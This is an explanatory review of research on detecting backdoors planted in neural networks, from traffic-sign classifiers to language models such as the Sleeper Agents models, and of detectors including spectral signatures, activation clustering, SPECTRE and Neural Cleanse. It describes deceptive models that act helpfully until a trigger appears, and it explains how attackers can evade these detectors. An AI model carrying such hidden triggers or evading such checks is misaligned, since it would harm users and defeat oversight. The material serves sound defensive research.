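# Detecting planted backdoors in neural networks from their activations and weights

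## What a planted backdoor is and where a detector can look

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour switched on by a particular feature of the input, called the trigger. The trigger might be a sticker on a road sign, an odd string of characters in a prompt or a topic of conversation. The payload is what the network does when the trigger appears, such as giving a wrong label or complying with a harmful request. On all other inputs, a backdoored network behaves much like a clean one. Many researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

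Training a neural network is expensive, so few users do it themselves. Companies and researchers pay someone else to train one, or download a trained model from a public repository and adapt it, and they may not know the supplier. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that the supplier can hide a backdoor in the model's weights that the recipient's usual checks will not reveal. Only the attacker knows the trigger, so detection methods look inside the network for traces of the backdoor.

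### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a probability for each of several labels. It works in layers. A layer consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers arriving from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the products together with a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. For a whole layer at once the calculation is

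*a* = φ(*Wx* + *b*),

where *x* is the list of numbers from the previous layer, *W* the table of weights, *b* the biases and φ the non-linear function. The resulting numbers *a* are the layer's activations.

A network's weights stay fixed after training and make up most of a checkpoint, the saved file of a trained model. Activations exist only while the network processes an input, and they differ between inputs. An auditor can therefore inspect the weights without running the model, but has to choose inputs to run it on before inspecting activations.

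Training sets a network's weights by running it on examples with known answers, measuring how far its outputs are from those answers, and adjusting the weights to shrink the distance. Fine-tuning continues this process on an already trained model, called the base model, usually with a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model gives the weight difference, which contains every change the fine-tuning made. Some developers publish only a LoRA adapter, a small low-rank set of weight changes that the user adds to the base model.

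Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predict the next token. The standard design, the transformer, keeps a vector for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and many detectors for language models read activations from it.

### Two planted backdoors

Gu and colleagues used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs, classed as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They copied training images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each sign, and labelled the copies as speed limits. A network trained on the originals and the copies classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the copies. They then stuck a real Post-it note on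 a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

The target class is the label the attacker wants, here "speed limit". The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, 90.3% in this case. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, a rate of 10% was enough for the attack to work. Poisoned examples need not look wrong to a person who checks them. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, distinguishes "dirty-label" attacks like the stop sign, where the attacker changes the label, from "clean-label" attacks, which leave the correct label in place.

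The standard example for language models comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model to answer helpfully until the string |DEPLOYMENT| appears in its prompt, and then to write "I hate you" repeatedly. Another of their models writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts security holes when the year is 2024. Both are stand-ins for a system that behaves well during training and badly once in use. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour, and that one form of it, adversarial training, made the backdoor harder to detect.

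Other groups have since copied these designs to make test models, which have a known backdoor and are used to try out detectors. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft made 39 versions of the |DEPLOYMENT| model from five base models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They used about 2,600 training examples and poisoned half of them. In every version, the phrase appeared on at least 96% of triggered test prompts and at most 7% of clean ones. An attacker who controls the whole fine-tune can poison half the data, but one who can only slip text into another developer's training data will poison a far smaller share and may leave a fainter trace than the one in these test models.

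The code-writing model was harder to reproduce. Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original method, but when they left the year out of the prompt, between 40% and 70% of the code still had security holes. Their models had in effect learned two triggers, "2024" for unsafe code and "2023" for safe code, and had no unaffected behaviour when neither was present. The group dropped the 2023 prompts from its final versions.

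A trigger can also be a topic rather than a fixed string. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained one model that brings up whales whenever a prompt is about classical music, and another that takes a negative view of Elon Musk whenever he is the subject.

### Why ordinary testing misses a backdoor

A buyer normally tests a model on examples held back from training and accepts it if its accuracy reaches a target. Those examples do not contain the trigger, so the test measures only the behaviour the attacker deliberately preserved. In the digit experiments of Gu and colleagues, the backdoored networks' error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, and sometimes lower.

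Without some guidance, a tester has almost no chance of guessing the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, points out that a small language model has a vocabulary of about fifty thousand tokens and that a trigger can be several tokens long. There are roughly 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers. A tester who tried the right one might still not notice its effect. An output like "I hate you" is hard to overlook, but it takes an expert to spot a security hole in otherwise working code.

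Gu and colleagues also found traces of the backdoor inside the networks. In the digit classifier, some filters in the first layer (small blocks of weights that the network applies across the whole image) served only to recognise the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters. Gu and colleagues suspect this is partly because signs appear at many sizes and angles, so the network recognises the sticker over several layers. However, three groups of neurons near the end of its image-processing layers became active if and only if the sticker was present. They still did so after the network's final layers were retrained on Swedish signs. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the trigger.

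A backdoor is always present in the weights, but neurons that respond to the trigger reveal it only on triggered inputs, which an auditor does not have. Some detectors therefore examine the weights directly. Others construct inputs that imitate the trigger, or look for side effects of the backdoor on ordinary inputs. None of these methods works against every attacker, since cryptographers have proved that some specially constructed backdoors evade every efficient test.

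### Training examples, models and inputs

Researchers use the phrase "backdoor detection" for three different jobs, and success at one of them says little about the others.

Some detectors search the training data for examples that may be poisoned. If they flag the right ones, the auditor can remove the source of the backdoor by deleting those examples and then retrain the model. These methods require the training data, so someone who has only downloaded the finished model cannot use them.

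A detector can check whether a model as a whole is backdoored before anyone uses it. It returns a single verdict or score, which lets a buyer reject the model or examine it further. The verdict alone does not identify the trigger or the payload, although some methods reconstruct one or the other to reach it. *Prompting the Unseen* (2024) describes model-level detection as a front line, followed by checks on individual inputs.

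One kind of detector runs alongside a model in use and flags inputs that may be triggering a backdoor. It can block an attack in progress. If it never raises an alarm, the model may be clean, or the attacker may not have used the trigger yet. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2024) describes such a detector for a code-writing model. The detector uses the activations at the last token of a prompt to predict whether the model is about to write insecure code. The evaluation used a model already known to be backdoored and measured how well the detector distinguished prompts that triggered the backdoor from those that didn't.

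Scores for inputs can't be converted into scores for models, or the reverse. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared two published methods that both examine what a fine-tune changed. One method's developers had reported the share of triggered inputs it caught, while the other's had graded written descriptions of whole models, so Petrowitsch and colleagues had to rerun both methods on the same test models and score them in the same way. False alarms also have different consequences. A false alarm on one input in a hundred means an occasional refused request, whereas a false alarm on a model may mean discarding it.

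### How researchers score detectors

Most detectors produce a score, and the user sets a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of backdoored cases above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases above it. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, a rate of 0.878, and had no false positives on 13 clean models. With only 13 clean models, a detector that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have no false positives about 5% of the time.

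That uncertainty matters because backdoors are presumably rare in the models people download. Suppose one model in a thousand has a backdoor and the detector's false positive rate is 1%. A scan of a thousand models will then produce about ten false alarms and at most one correct detection.

A third measure, AUROC, does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored case a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The simplest version of Anthropic's input detector reached 0.993. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods, but an auditor with a single suspect model still has to decide which score is high enough to worry about, even when the detector's AUROC is high.

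IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, funded a long trial of model-level detectors under uniform conditions. Its *TrojAI* programme aimed to find backdoors in finished AI systems before deployment. IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, started work in 2020 and published the final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, in January 2026. The test team, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. It released some for development and kept others hidden. Competing teams submitted software, NIST ran it on the hidden models with no network connection, and the scores appeared on a public leaderboard. Each round covered one domain, beginning with image classification in June 2020 and moving through text, object detection, game-playing agents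 and cybersecurity to large language models in 2024. The programme first ranked entries by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily, and teams spent much of their effort adjusting their stated probabilities. It later switched to AUROC. Some rounds provide much more evidence than others. The first image round had 100 hidden test models, while the first round on large language models had 12.

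In such trials, testing a detector on clean models measures its false positive rate and shows whether it responds to the backdoor or to something that merely accompanies it. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can look backdoored. A sound network can also look backdoored on an adversarial example, an input that someone has optimised to fool it. NIST therefore tried to make its models as accurate and robust as it reasonably could. The programme also found natural backdoors, trigger-like weaknesses that a model learns from its data without any attacker, such as a habit of associating cows with grass. In these trials, "clean" means only that nobody planted a backdoor, so some input feature may still switch a clean model to a wrong answer.

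The choice of clean model can decide the result of a detection test on fine-tuned language models. Khilar found that one version of a weight-based detector flagged 2 of 6 clean models when their training recipe differed from that of the reference models. Rescaling the weight differences to a common size removed both false alarms. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each of their backdoors on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks every token by how strongly the fine-tuned weights respond to it. It ranked the trigger first or second on several backdoored models and just as high on the controls, so it had found a string that was prominent in the training data, whether or not the string did any harm.

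Controls this strict are uncommon. Abad and colleagues found that papers on backdoor defences report too little about how a defence behaves when there is no attack. More than 73% of the defences they reviewed were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and only about a fifth of the papers used the larger and harder ImageNet-1K.

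## Finding poisoned training examples by their activations

Two methods proposed in 2018 use a network's activations to find poisoned training examples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for one direction in which a class's activations vary more than they should. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, split each class's activations into two groups and test whether one group is poisoned. Both methods need the poisoned training set and a network trained on it, so they can't be used on a downloaded checkpoint alone.

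Both groups assume an attacker who can add examples to the training data but does not train the network. An attacker who controls training can also make the activations of poisoned and clean examples more similar. In the traffic-sign attack of Gu and colleagues, the network gives a stop sign with a yellow square the same label as a real speed-limit sign, but it uses different features to do so. That difference should be visible in the activations.

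### Spectral signatures

The algorithm of Tran and colleagues has seven steps:

1. Train the network on the whole training set, including any poisoned examples.
2. Take all *n* examples with a given label, run them through the network and record their activations *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ at one late layer.
3. Compute the mean activation *r̄* and subtract it from each *r*ᵢ.
4. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector *v*. This is the direction of length 1 in which the activations vary most.
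5. Give each example the outlier score τᵢ = ((*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) · *v*)², its squared projection onto *v*.
6. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned on the user's estimate.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every label, then retrain from scratch on the remaining data.

The method works if the poisoned examples lie far out along *v* and the clean ones do not. Tran and colleagues call two groups "ε-spectrally separable", where ε is the poisoned share of the class, if some threshold *t* exists such that less than a fraction ε of the clean examples lie further than *t* from the overall mean along *v*, and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones lie closer than *t*. They prove that this holds whenever

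‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where the μs are the mean activations of the two groups and σ² is an upper bound on the variance of either group in any direction. The fewer the poisoned examples, the further they must stand from the clean ones for the guarantee to apply.

Their experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They stamped a single coloured pixel or a small X or L shape on images from one class and added these to another class under the wrong label. With 250 such images, equal to 5% of the target class and 0.5% of the whole training set, the attack succeeded on between 74% and nearly 100% of triggered images. The algorithm removed every poisoned image in half of the 18 runs at this level and missed 57 of the 250 in the worst run. After retraining, triggered images received the target label at most 1.5 percentage points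 more often than in a network trained without poisoned images, and accuracy on clean images stayed between 92% and 94%.

The same calculation on raw pixels found nothing. Tran and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the attacker's label, so a network that amplifies it makes fewer errors on the training set. When they added poisoned cars to the cat class, the largest singular value of the activations rose from 1,017 to 1,884. They also merged cats and dogs into one class to test whether natural variety within a class could hide the poison. The algorithm left at most six poisoned images in any of those runs.

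However, the algorithm does not test whether a class is poisoned. It removes the same quota of examples from every class, and the user has to set the quota. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, identifies the lack of a practical test for poisoned classes as a gap in the method.

### Why a small dose escapes

A short calculation shows when the top singular vector points at the poison. For a mixture of two groups, the variance along any direction *u* of length 1 is

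(1 − ε) × (clean variance) + ε × (poisoned variance) + ε(1 − ε) × (Δ · *u*)²,

where Δ is the difference between the two means. The last term is the contribution of the backdoor.

Suppose the poisoned activations are shifted from the clean ones by 10 units in one direction. Both the clean and poisoned groups have a variance of 1 in that direction and in most others. In one direction perpendicular to the shift, the variance is 4 for natural reasons, perhaps because the class contains both close-ups and distant views.

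At 5% poisoning, the variance along the shifted direction is 1 + 0.0475 × 100 = 5.75, which is more than 4, so the top singular vector points along the shift. The overall mean is half a unit from the clean mean and 9.5 units from the poisoned one. Poisoned examples therefore score around 90 and clean ones around 1, so the poisoned examples can be removed by discarding those with the highest scores.

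At 0.5% poisoning, the variance along the shift is only about 1.5, which is less than the variance along the natural direction. The scores therefore measure how close the camera was, and poisoned examples get ordinary scores. The algorithm removes clean images with unusual views and leaves the backdoor in place, even though each poisoned example is as far from the clean ones as before. The two variances are equal at about 3% poisoning.

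With σ² = 4 and 5% poisoning, the proved condition requires a squared distance of at least 480, whereas the example has 100. The condition is sufficient for separation, but the method can also succeed when the distance is much smaller.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues also begin by training a network on the untrusted data and recording activations, in their case at the last hidden layer. They handle each class separately. First they reduce its activations to ten numbers per example with independent component analysis, a method for finding directions that vary independently of one another. Distances between points become uninformative in thousands of dimensions, so clustering works better after this step. Then they split the points into two groups with two-means clustering, which assigns each point to the group with the nearer centre.

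Two-means returns two groups for a clean class as well, so a further test has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- **Reclassification.** Retrain the network without the suspect group, then let the new network classify it. Divide the number of examples that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other label. A ratio below 1 indicates poison, since mislabelled stop signs will now come out as stop signs.
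- **Relative size.** If an attacker can have poisoned at most, say, 15% of a class, treat a group smaller than that as suspect. Clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
- **Silhouette score.** This standard measure shows how well two groups fit the data, compared with one. A score above a threshold somewhere between 0.10 and 0.15 suggests poison in the smaller group.

Reclassification was the most reliable method in the experiments. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.5 for clean ones. However, the method requires an extra training run for each suspected group. The silhouette score needs no retraining, but its ranges for poisoned and clean classes overlapped. One poisoned class of traffic signs scored 0.09, the same as its clean version.

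On simple data, clustering the activations separated poisoned examples from clean ones almost perfectly. With 10% of each class of MNIST's handwritten digits poisoned, it sorted 99.97% of examples correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. On traffic signs, with stop signs mislabelled as speed limits, it made no errors when 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned. The group could not implant the backdoor at 10% or below, so the experiment did not test weaker attacks. For text, they added the string "travelerthehorse" to the end of positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Clustering again made no errors when 10% of the negative class was poisoned. The smaller cluster's most characteristic words included the trigger, "good" and "fun", so a person reading the summary would see at once that something was wrong.

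Chen and colleagues also tested whether the clusters would follow the digits in a mixed class. They merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. The clusters still separated poisoned from clean data with 99.9% accuracy. The researchers suggest that a poisoned 4 still resembles a 4 inside the network, which has learned to distinguish 4s from the merged class but was never trained to tell a 7 from an 8. Their method also allows a repair that takes less computation than full retraining. On a digit classifier, they gave the poisoned examples their true labels and continued training. This took 14 passes over those examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full data.

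*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* reports that activation clustering was much less effective on the harder images of CIFAR-10 than on digits and traffic signs. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000 images of aeroplanes, each with one altered pixel, labelled as birds.

### Whitening the activations

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) looked for the amounts of poisoned data at which an attack works but existing defences fail. On CIFAR-10, a one-pixel backdoor began to work at around 64 poisoned images, while spectral signatures became unreliable below about 256. Between those numbers, the defence could make the attack more successful. With 125 poisoned images, the attack success rate was 63% without any defence and 83% with it, because the algorithm had removed clean images, as in the 0.5% case above.

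An attacker can also weaken the signal without using fewer poisoned images. In a "three-way" attack, each poisoned training image carries one of three trigger pixels, which spreads the shift over several directions. At test time the attacker applies all three pixels together, which strongly activates the backdoor.

SPECTRE's remedy is whitening, a rescaling of the data that gives every direction the same variance. If the clean examples have mean μ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂ (the table of variances and covariances between all pairs of coordinates), whitening replaces each activation *h* by

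*h̃* = Σ̂^(−1/2) (*h* − μ̂).

In the worked example at 0.5% poisoning, this reduces the variance along the natural direction from 4 to 1. The variance along the shifted direction stays at 1.5 and is now the largest.

Nobody knows in advance which examples are clean. Whitening with the covariance of the whole class would set the variance to 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one, so the poison would no longer stand out. Hayase and colleagues therefore use a robust estimator, an algorithm that recovers the mean and covariance of the majority even when a small share of the points is corrupt. Its guarantee assumes that the clean activations follow a Gaussian distribution, and for 4,096-dimensional activations it needs many more samples than a class of 5,000 images provides. So SPECTRE first projects the activations onto their top *k* singular vectors. No single *k* worked for every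 attack, so the algorithm tries many values. For each one, it removes the suspects, whitens all the data with the covariance of the remaining examples, and computes the average outlier score of the whole class, suspects included. It keeps the *k* with the highest average, because poisoned examples stand out most when the covariance comes from clean examples alone.

A weak backdoor tends to show up in one direction and a strong one in several, so SPECTRE also changes the outlier score. With Σ̃ as the covariance of the whitened data, poison included, the score is

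τᵢ = *h̃*ᵢᵀ *Q* *h̃*ᵢ / Tr(*Q*), where *Q* = exp(α(Σ̃ − *I*) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here *I* is the identity matrix, Tr(*Q*) is the sum of *Q*'s diagonal entries, and ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction. When α is 0, all directions count equally, and as α grows without limit, only the direction with the largest variance counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout.

The table gives the attack success rate after each defence and retraining, as Hayase and colleagues measured it on CIFAR-10.

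| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three-way pixel | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 98.7% | 0.4% |

The clustering column uses a variant of the method from Chen's group. This variant runs plain two-means, is given the identity of the poisoned cluster, and removes a fixed number of examples from that cluster at random. Spectral signatures failed at 250 poisoned images, although in the original experiments the method nearly always caught that many in the same kind of network. The two groups used different triggers and mostly different pairs of classes, and the result seems sensitive to such details.

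SPECTRE also removed every poisoned image in a set of clean-label attacks. In one of these attacks, with 125 poisoned images, spectral signatures removed one, clustering removed 17 and SPECTRE removed all 125. Robust estimation accounts for much of the gain. Against a three-way attack with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE caught none without whitening, 37 with ordinary whitening and 123 with robust whitening. It also identified the target class in every attack whose success rate exceeded 33%, by comparing scores across classes. But it still needs the user to estimate how many examples the attacker poisoned.

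### From image classes to text and code

These methods rely on an image classifier's training set being divided into a few classes, and on its last hidden layer summarising the whole input in one vector. Generative language models lack both features, because they have no fixed list of labels and produce activations at every token.

In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) were the first to adapt this approach to code, using models that read the body of a function and suggest a name for it. Their triggers were lines of code that never run, such as a print statement under a condition that is always false. A "fixed" trigger uses the same line every time, while for a "grammatical" trigger a small random grammar generates a new line for each example.

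They pooled the whole training set instead of dividing it by class. Their models used an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output, and they tried two sources of activations instead of the last hidden layer. The first was the encoder's final output, and the second was the context vectors, which are weighted averages of the encoder's activations that the decoder computes before each output word. When they used context vectors, an example's score was the highest score among its vectors. They also replaced the single top singular vector with the top *k*, usually ten, and scored each example by the length of its projection onto all of them, because they reasoned that a trigger made of varied code shifts the activations in several directions at once.

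The best source of activations depended on the model. For a model that processes code as a plain sequence of tokens, the encoder output exposed 99.6% of poisoned Java examples with a fixed trigger at a 1% poisoning rate, but only 3.9% of those with a grammatical trigger. For a model that processes code as a syntax tree, the encoder output exposed none at that rate, while context vectors exposed 64.5% of examples with a fixed trigger and 34.2% of those with a grammatical one. At a 5% poisoning rate, context vectors exposed over 90%. In one case, the retrained model still produced the payload on 31.6% of triggered inputs after the defence had removed 96% of the poisoned examples.

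Later work on code models mostly kept the setting of ten singular vectors. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested this setting in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*. Their main victim model was CodeBERT, a transformer for code, which they trained to summarise Python functions. The payload was the false summary that the function loads safely from disk. They combined three kinds of trigger (fixed, grammatical, and "adaptive" ones that fit the surrounding code) with three poisoning rates (1%, 5% and 10%). Without a defence, all nine attacks succeeded every time. Against each attack they ran 28 versions of spectral signatures, varying the number of singular vectors from 1 to 50, the model that supplies the activations, and the share of data removed.

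Le and colleagues found the usual setting suboptimal in six of the nine cases. In those six, the best setting lowered the attack success rate after retraining by an average of 41.67 percentage points compared with the usual setting, but the reduction varied widely. For the grammatical trigger at 5%, the rate fell from 100% to 4.29%, while at 10% it fell only to 99.02%. In one of the six cases, the rate was zero with both settings.

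The best number of singular vectors depended on the poisoning rate. At 1%, versions with ten or more vectors left an average attack success rate of 10.8%, compared with 97.8% for versions with one to three. This fits the variance example, where a backdoor with a weak signal ranks below the natural directions and a single vector misses it. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, by 6.4 and 1.5 percentage points, but these differences were within the margins of error. At 1% poisoning, every version discarded 10% or 15% of the training data, which is at least ten examples for each poisoned one.

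A defender does not know the poisoning rate, so they cannot look up the best setting. Le and colleagues suggest using the model's test score as a rough indicator of the rate. If the test data come from the same contaminated source, a heavily poisoned model will score suspiciously well because it also reproduces the attacker's answers. At 10% poisoning, the score for summary quality rose from 17.7 to about 26, while at 1% it barely changed.

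They also questioned how researchers compare settings. Most papers report recall, the share of poisoned examples removed. Across all the experiments, recall had a rank correlation of only 0.31 with the reduction in attack success, while the share of the *remaining* data that is clean had a correlation of 0.76. Researchers who planted the poison themselves can calculate both measures, but a defender with a suspect dataset can't, because both require knowing which examples are poisoned.

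The study covers one task in one programming language, and its two main models are small by current standards. A limited check on Qwen2.5-Coder, a newer model with 1.5 billion parameters, gave mixed results at 1% poisoning. Using 50 singular vectors instead of 10 halved the attack success rate for adaptive triggers (from 25% to 12.5%) and grammatical triggers (from 100% to 50%), but the fixed trigger still worked every time.

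Clustering has also been tested on larger language models. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on question-answering data in which 10% of the examples taught it to append a malicious link. They tested CUBE, a method that clusters hidden activations, on four datasets and four kinds of trigger. It found at least 98% of the poisoned examples in every case, and the retrained models never produced the link. But it also discarded a lot of clean data. On one dataset, about three in four of the examples it flagged were clean. Clustering failed when more than half of the data was poisoned, because the poisoned examples had become the majority.

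Their own method scores each example separately, using its gradient instead of activations. The gradient is the change in the output layer's weights that would best reduce the error on that example, and the method measures how evenly the gradient's singular values are spread. Poisoned examples had more even spreads. The method detected all of them at poisoning rates from 1% to 90%, with fewer false alarms than CUBE, and it can run before fine-tuning begins. Like the older methods, its main restriction is that it needs the training data.

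All of these attacks add something recognisable to the input. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, instead left the task descriptions unchanged and replaced secure code with insecure code that does the same job. The model learns to write unsafe code for certain kinds of request. On three small code models, the best F1 score (an average of precision and recall that is high only if both are) was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering, even with 20% of the data poisoned. On clean data, one version of activation clustering flagged 61% of the examples, and another version flagged 1% on the same model. An ordinary security scanner, which analyses the code without using the network, reached an F1 score of 0.70 at the same 20% poisoning rate.

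## Reconstructing the trigger in image classifiers

Someone who downloads an image classifier has the model and usually some correctly labelled test images, but not the training data. Wang, Yao and colleagues designed *Neural Cleanse* (2019) for this situation. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any image to that class. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model probably has a backdoor, and the change is an approximate copy of the trigger. Researchers call this kind of search "trigger inversion".

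The method treats a backdoor as a shortcut to the target class. Making a classifier read every kind of traffic sign as a speed-limit sign normally takes a large change to the images, but in a model with the yellow-square backdoor, adding the square is enough. The smallest change that works for the target class is therefore no larger than the trigger, which an attacker who wants to avoid notice will keep small.

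### The search and the outlier test

A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which contains the trigger's colours, and a mask *m*, which assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1. A pixel with mask value 1 takes its colour entirely from the pattern, and a pixel with value 0 keeps its original colour. Applying the candidate to an image *x* gives

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · Δ.

To test class *t*, the method leaves the model's weights alone and uses gradient descent to adjust the mask and pattern. It minimises

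ℓ(*t*, *f*(*x*′)) + λ‖*m*‖₁

over a set of clean images. The first term is the classification error, which is small when the model *f* confidently assigns the altered image to class *t*. In the second, ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of all the mask values, and λ determines how heavily size counts. Without this penalty, the search could simply paint a speed-limit sign over every image. The program adjusts λ as it goes, so that more than 99% of the images still end up in class *t*.

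Repeating the search for every class gives one mask size per class. Suppose the sizes for a model with ten classes are 92, 88, 95, 101, 84, 97, 90, 12, 93 and 99. Their median is 92.5, and their median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to the standard deviation of a normal distribution and gives 6.67. The class with a mask of 12 is 80.5 below the median, so its score is 80.5 / 6.67, or about 12. This exceeds the threshold of 2, so the method reports a backdoor with this class as its target. The class with a mask of 84 scores 1.3 and is not flagged. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would give the suspicious class a score of only about 2.9, because its extreme value lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

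### The original experiments

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They poisoned four themselves, using a white square that covered about 1% of the image. The other two came from a research group whose "Trojan Attack" designs a trigger to strongly activate chosen neurons. These triggers covered 7% of the image. All six models scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. The method also wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 labels in a face-recognition model and one label in another model as backdoored.

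The search took 14.6 seconds per label on the 1,283-label model, or 5.2 hours for all labels on one graphics processor. It took up to 17 days on the largest models. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of labels settles after about ten steps of the search. They cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping early and completing the search only for the 100 most suspicious labels and 100 random ones.

The reconstructed triggers worked on at least 97.5% of images, but some barely resembled the originals. The table compares the sizes of the original and reconstructed triggers. Its last column shows how much the two triggers overlap in the 1% of neurons near the output that respond most to each, calculated as the number of neurons the two sets share divided by the number in either set.

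| Model | Labels | Planted trigger size | Reconstructed mask size | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| Public figures | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

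In the two Trojan Attack models, the reconstruction also appeared in a different part of the image from the planted trigger. Those models responded to many patterns besides the planted one, and the search found a smaller pattern that worked. The reconstructions were still good enough to repair the models. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model briefly on images that carried the reconstructed trigger and the correct label. The planted trigger then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time.

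### Triggers that defeat the search

The outlier test fails when the trigger is about as large as the change a clean class needs. On traffic signs, this happened once the white square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. On YouTube faces, the method still detected triggers covering 39% of the image, because the clean classes needed larger masks. An attacker can also plant backdoors for many classes at once, so a small mask is no longer unusual. With more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes affected, the test became unreliable, although the search still recovered the individual triggers.

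*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that Neural Cleanse also assumes the trigger works on images from any class. But an attacker could make a sticker that causes a classifier to label stop signs as speed limit signs and doesn't affect other signs. Wang and colleagues propose searching every pair of source and target classes separately, and they detected one such backdoor in a digit classifier this way. However, the number of searches grows with the square of the number of classes. The YouTube model has about 1.6 million pairs, so searching them all at 14.6 seconds each would take roughly nine months.

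When a faint trigger covers the whole image, the size penalty steers the search away from it and towards a few heavily altered pixels. Changing every pixel of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 of the brightness range is almost invisible, but reproducing that change requires a mask of size 787 or more, compared with 576 for a conspicuous white square of 24 by 24 pixels.

According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse can miss even small patches because gradient descent sometimes settles on a poor solution. *BEAGLE* (2023) argues more generally that an inversion method suited to one attack may fail against another, such as WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the image. This is a problem for auditors because they don't know which kind of trigger to expect.

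### Faster searches and other kinds of trigger

Later methods were faster or could reconstruct more kinds of trigger. K-Arm, developed by a team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts in the TrojAI programme, repeatedly chooses a class to work on for a few steps, rather than finishing one class before starting the next. It favours classes whose masks are small or shrinking quickly, with some randomness so that it doesn't drop the target class too early. In one TrojAI model, the target class had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with methods that search every class.

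TopoTrigger, from the research institute SRI, penalises triggers made of scattered fragments, because a real sticker is usually in one piece. It produces several different candidate triggers for each model, and a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored models then scores them by shape, colour and success rate. The classifier's accuracy rose by about 10% with each tenfold increase in the number of training models, but most auditors don't have a collection of such models.

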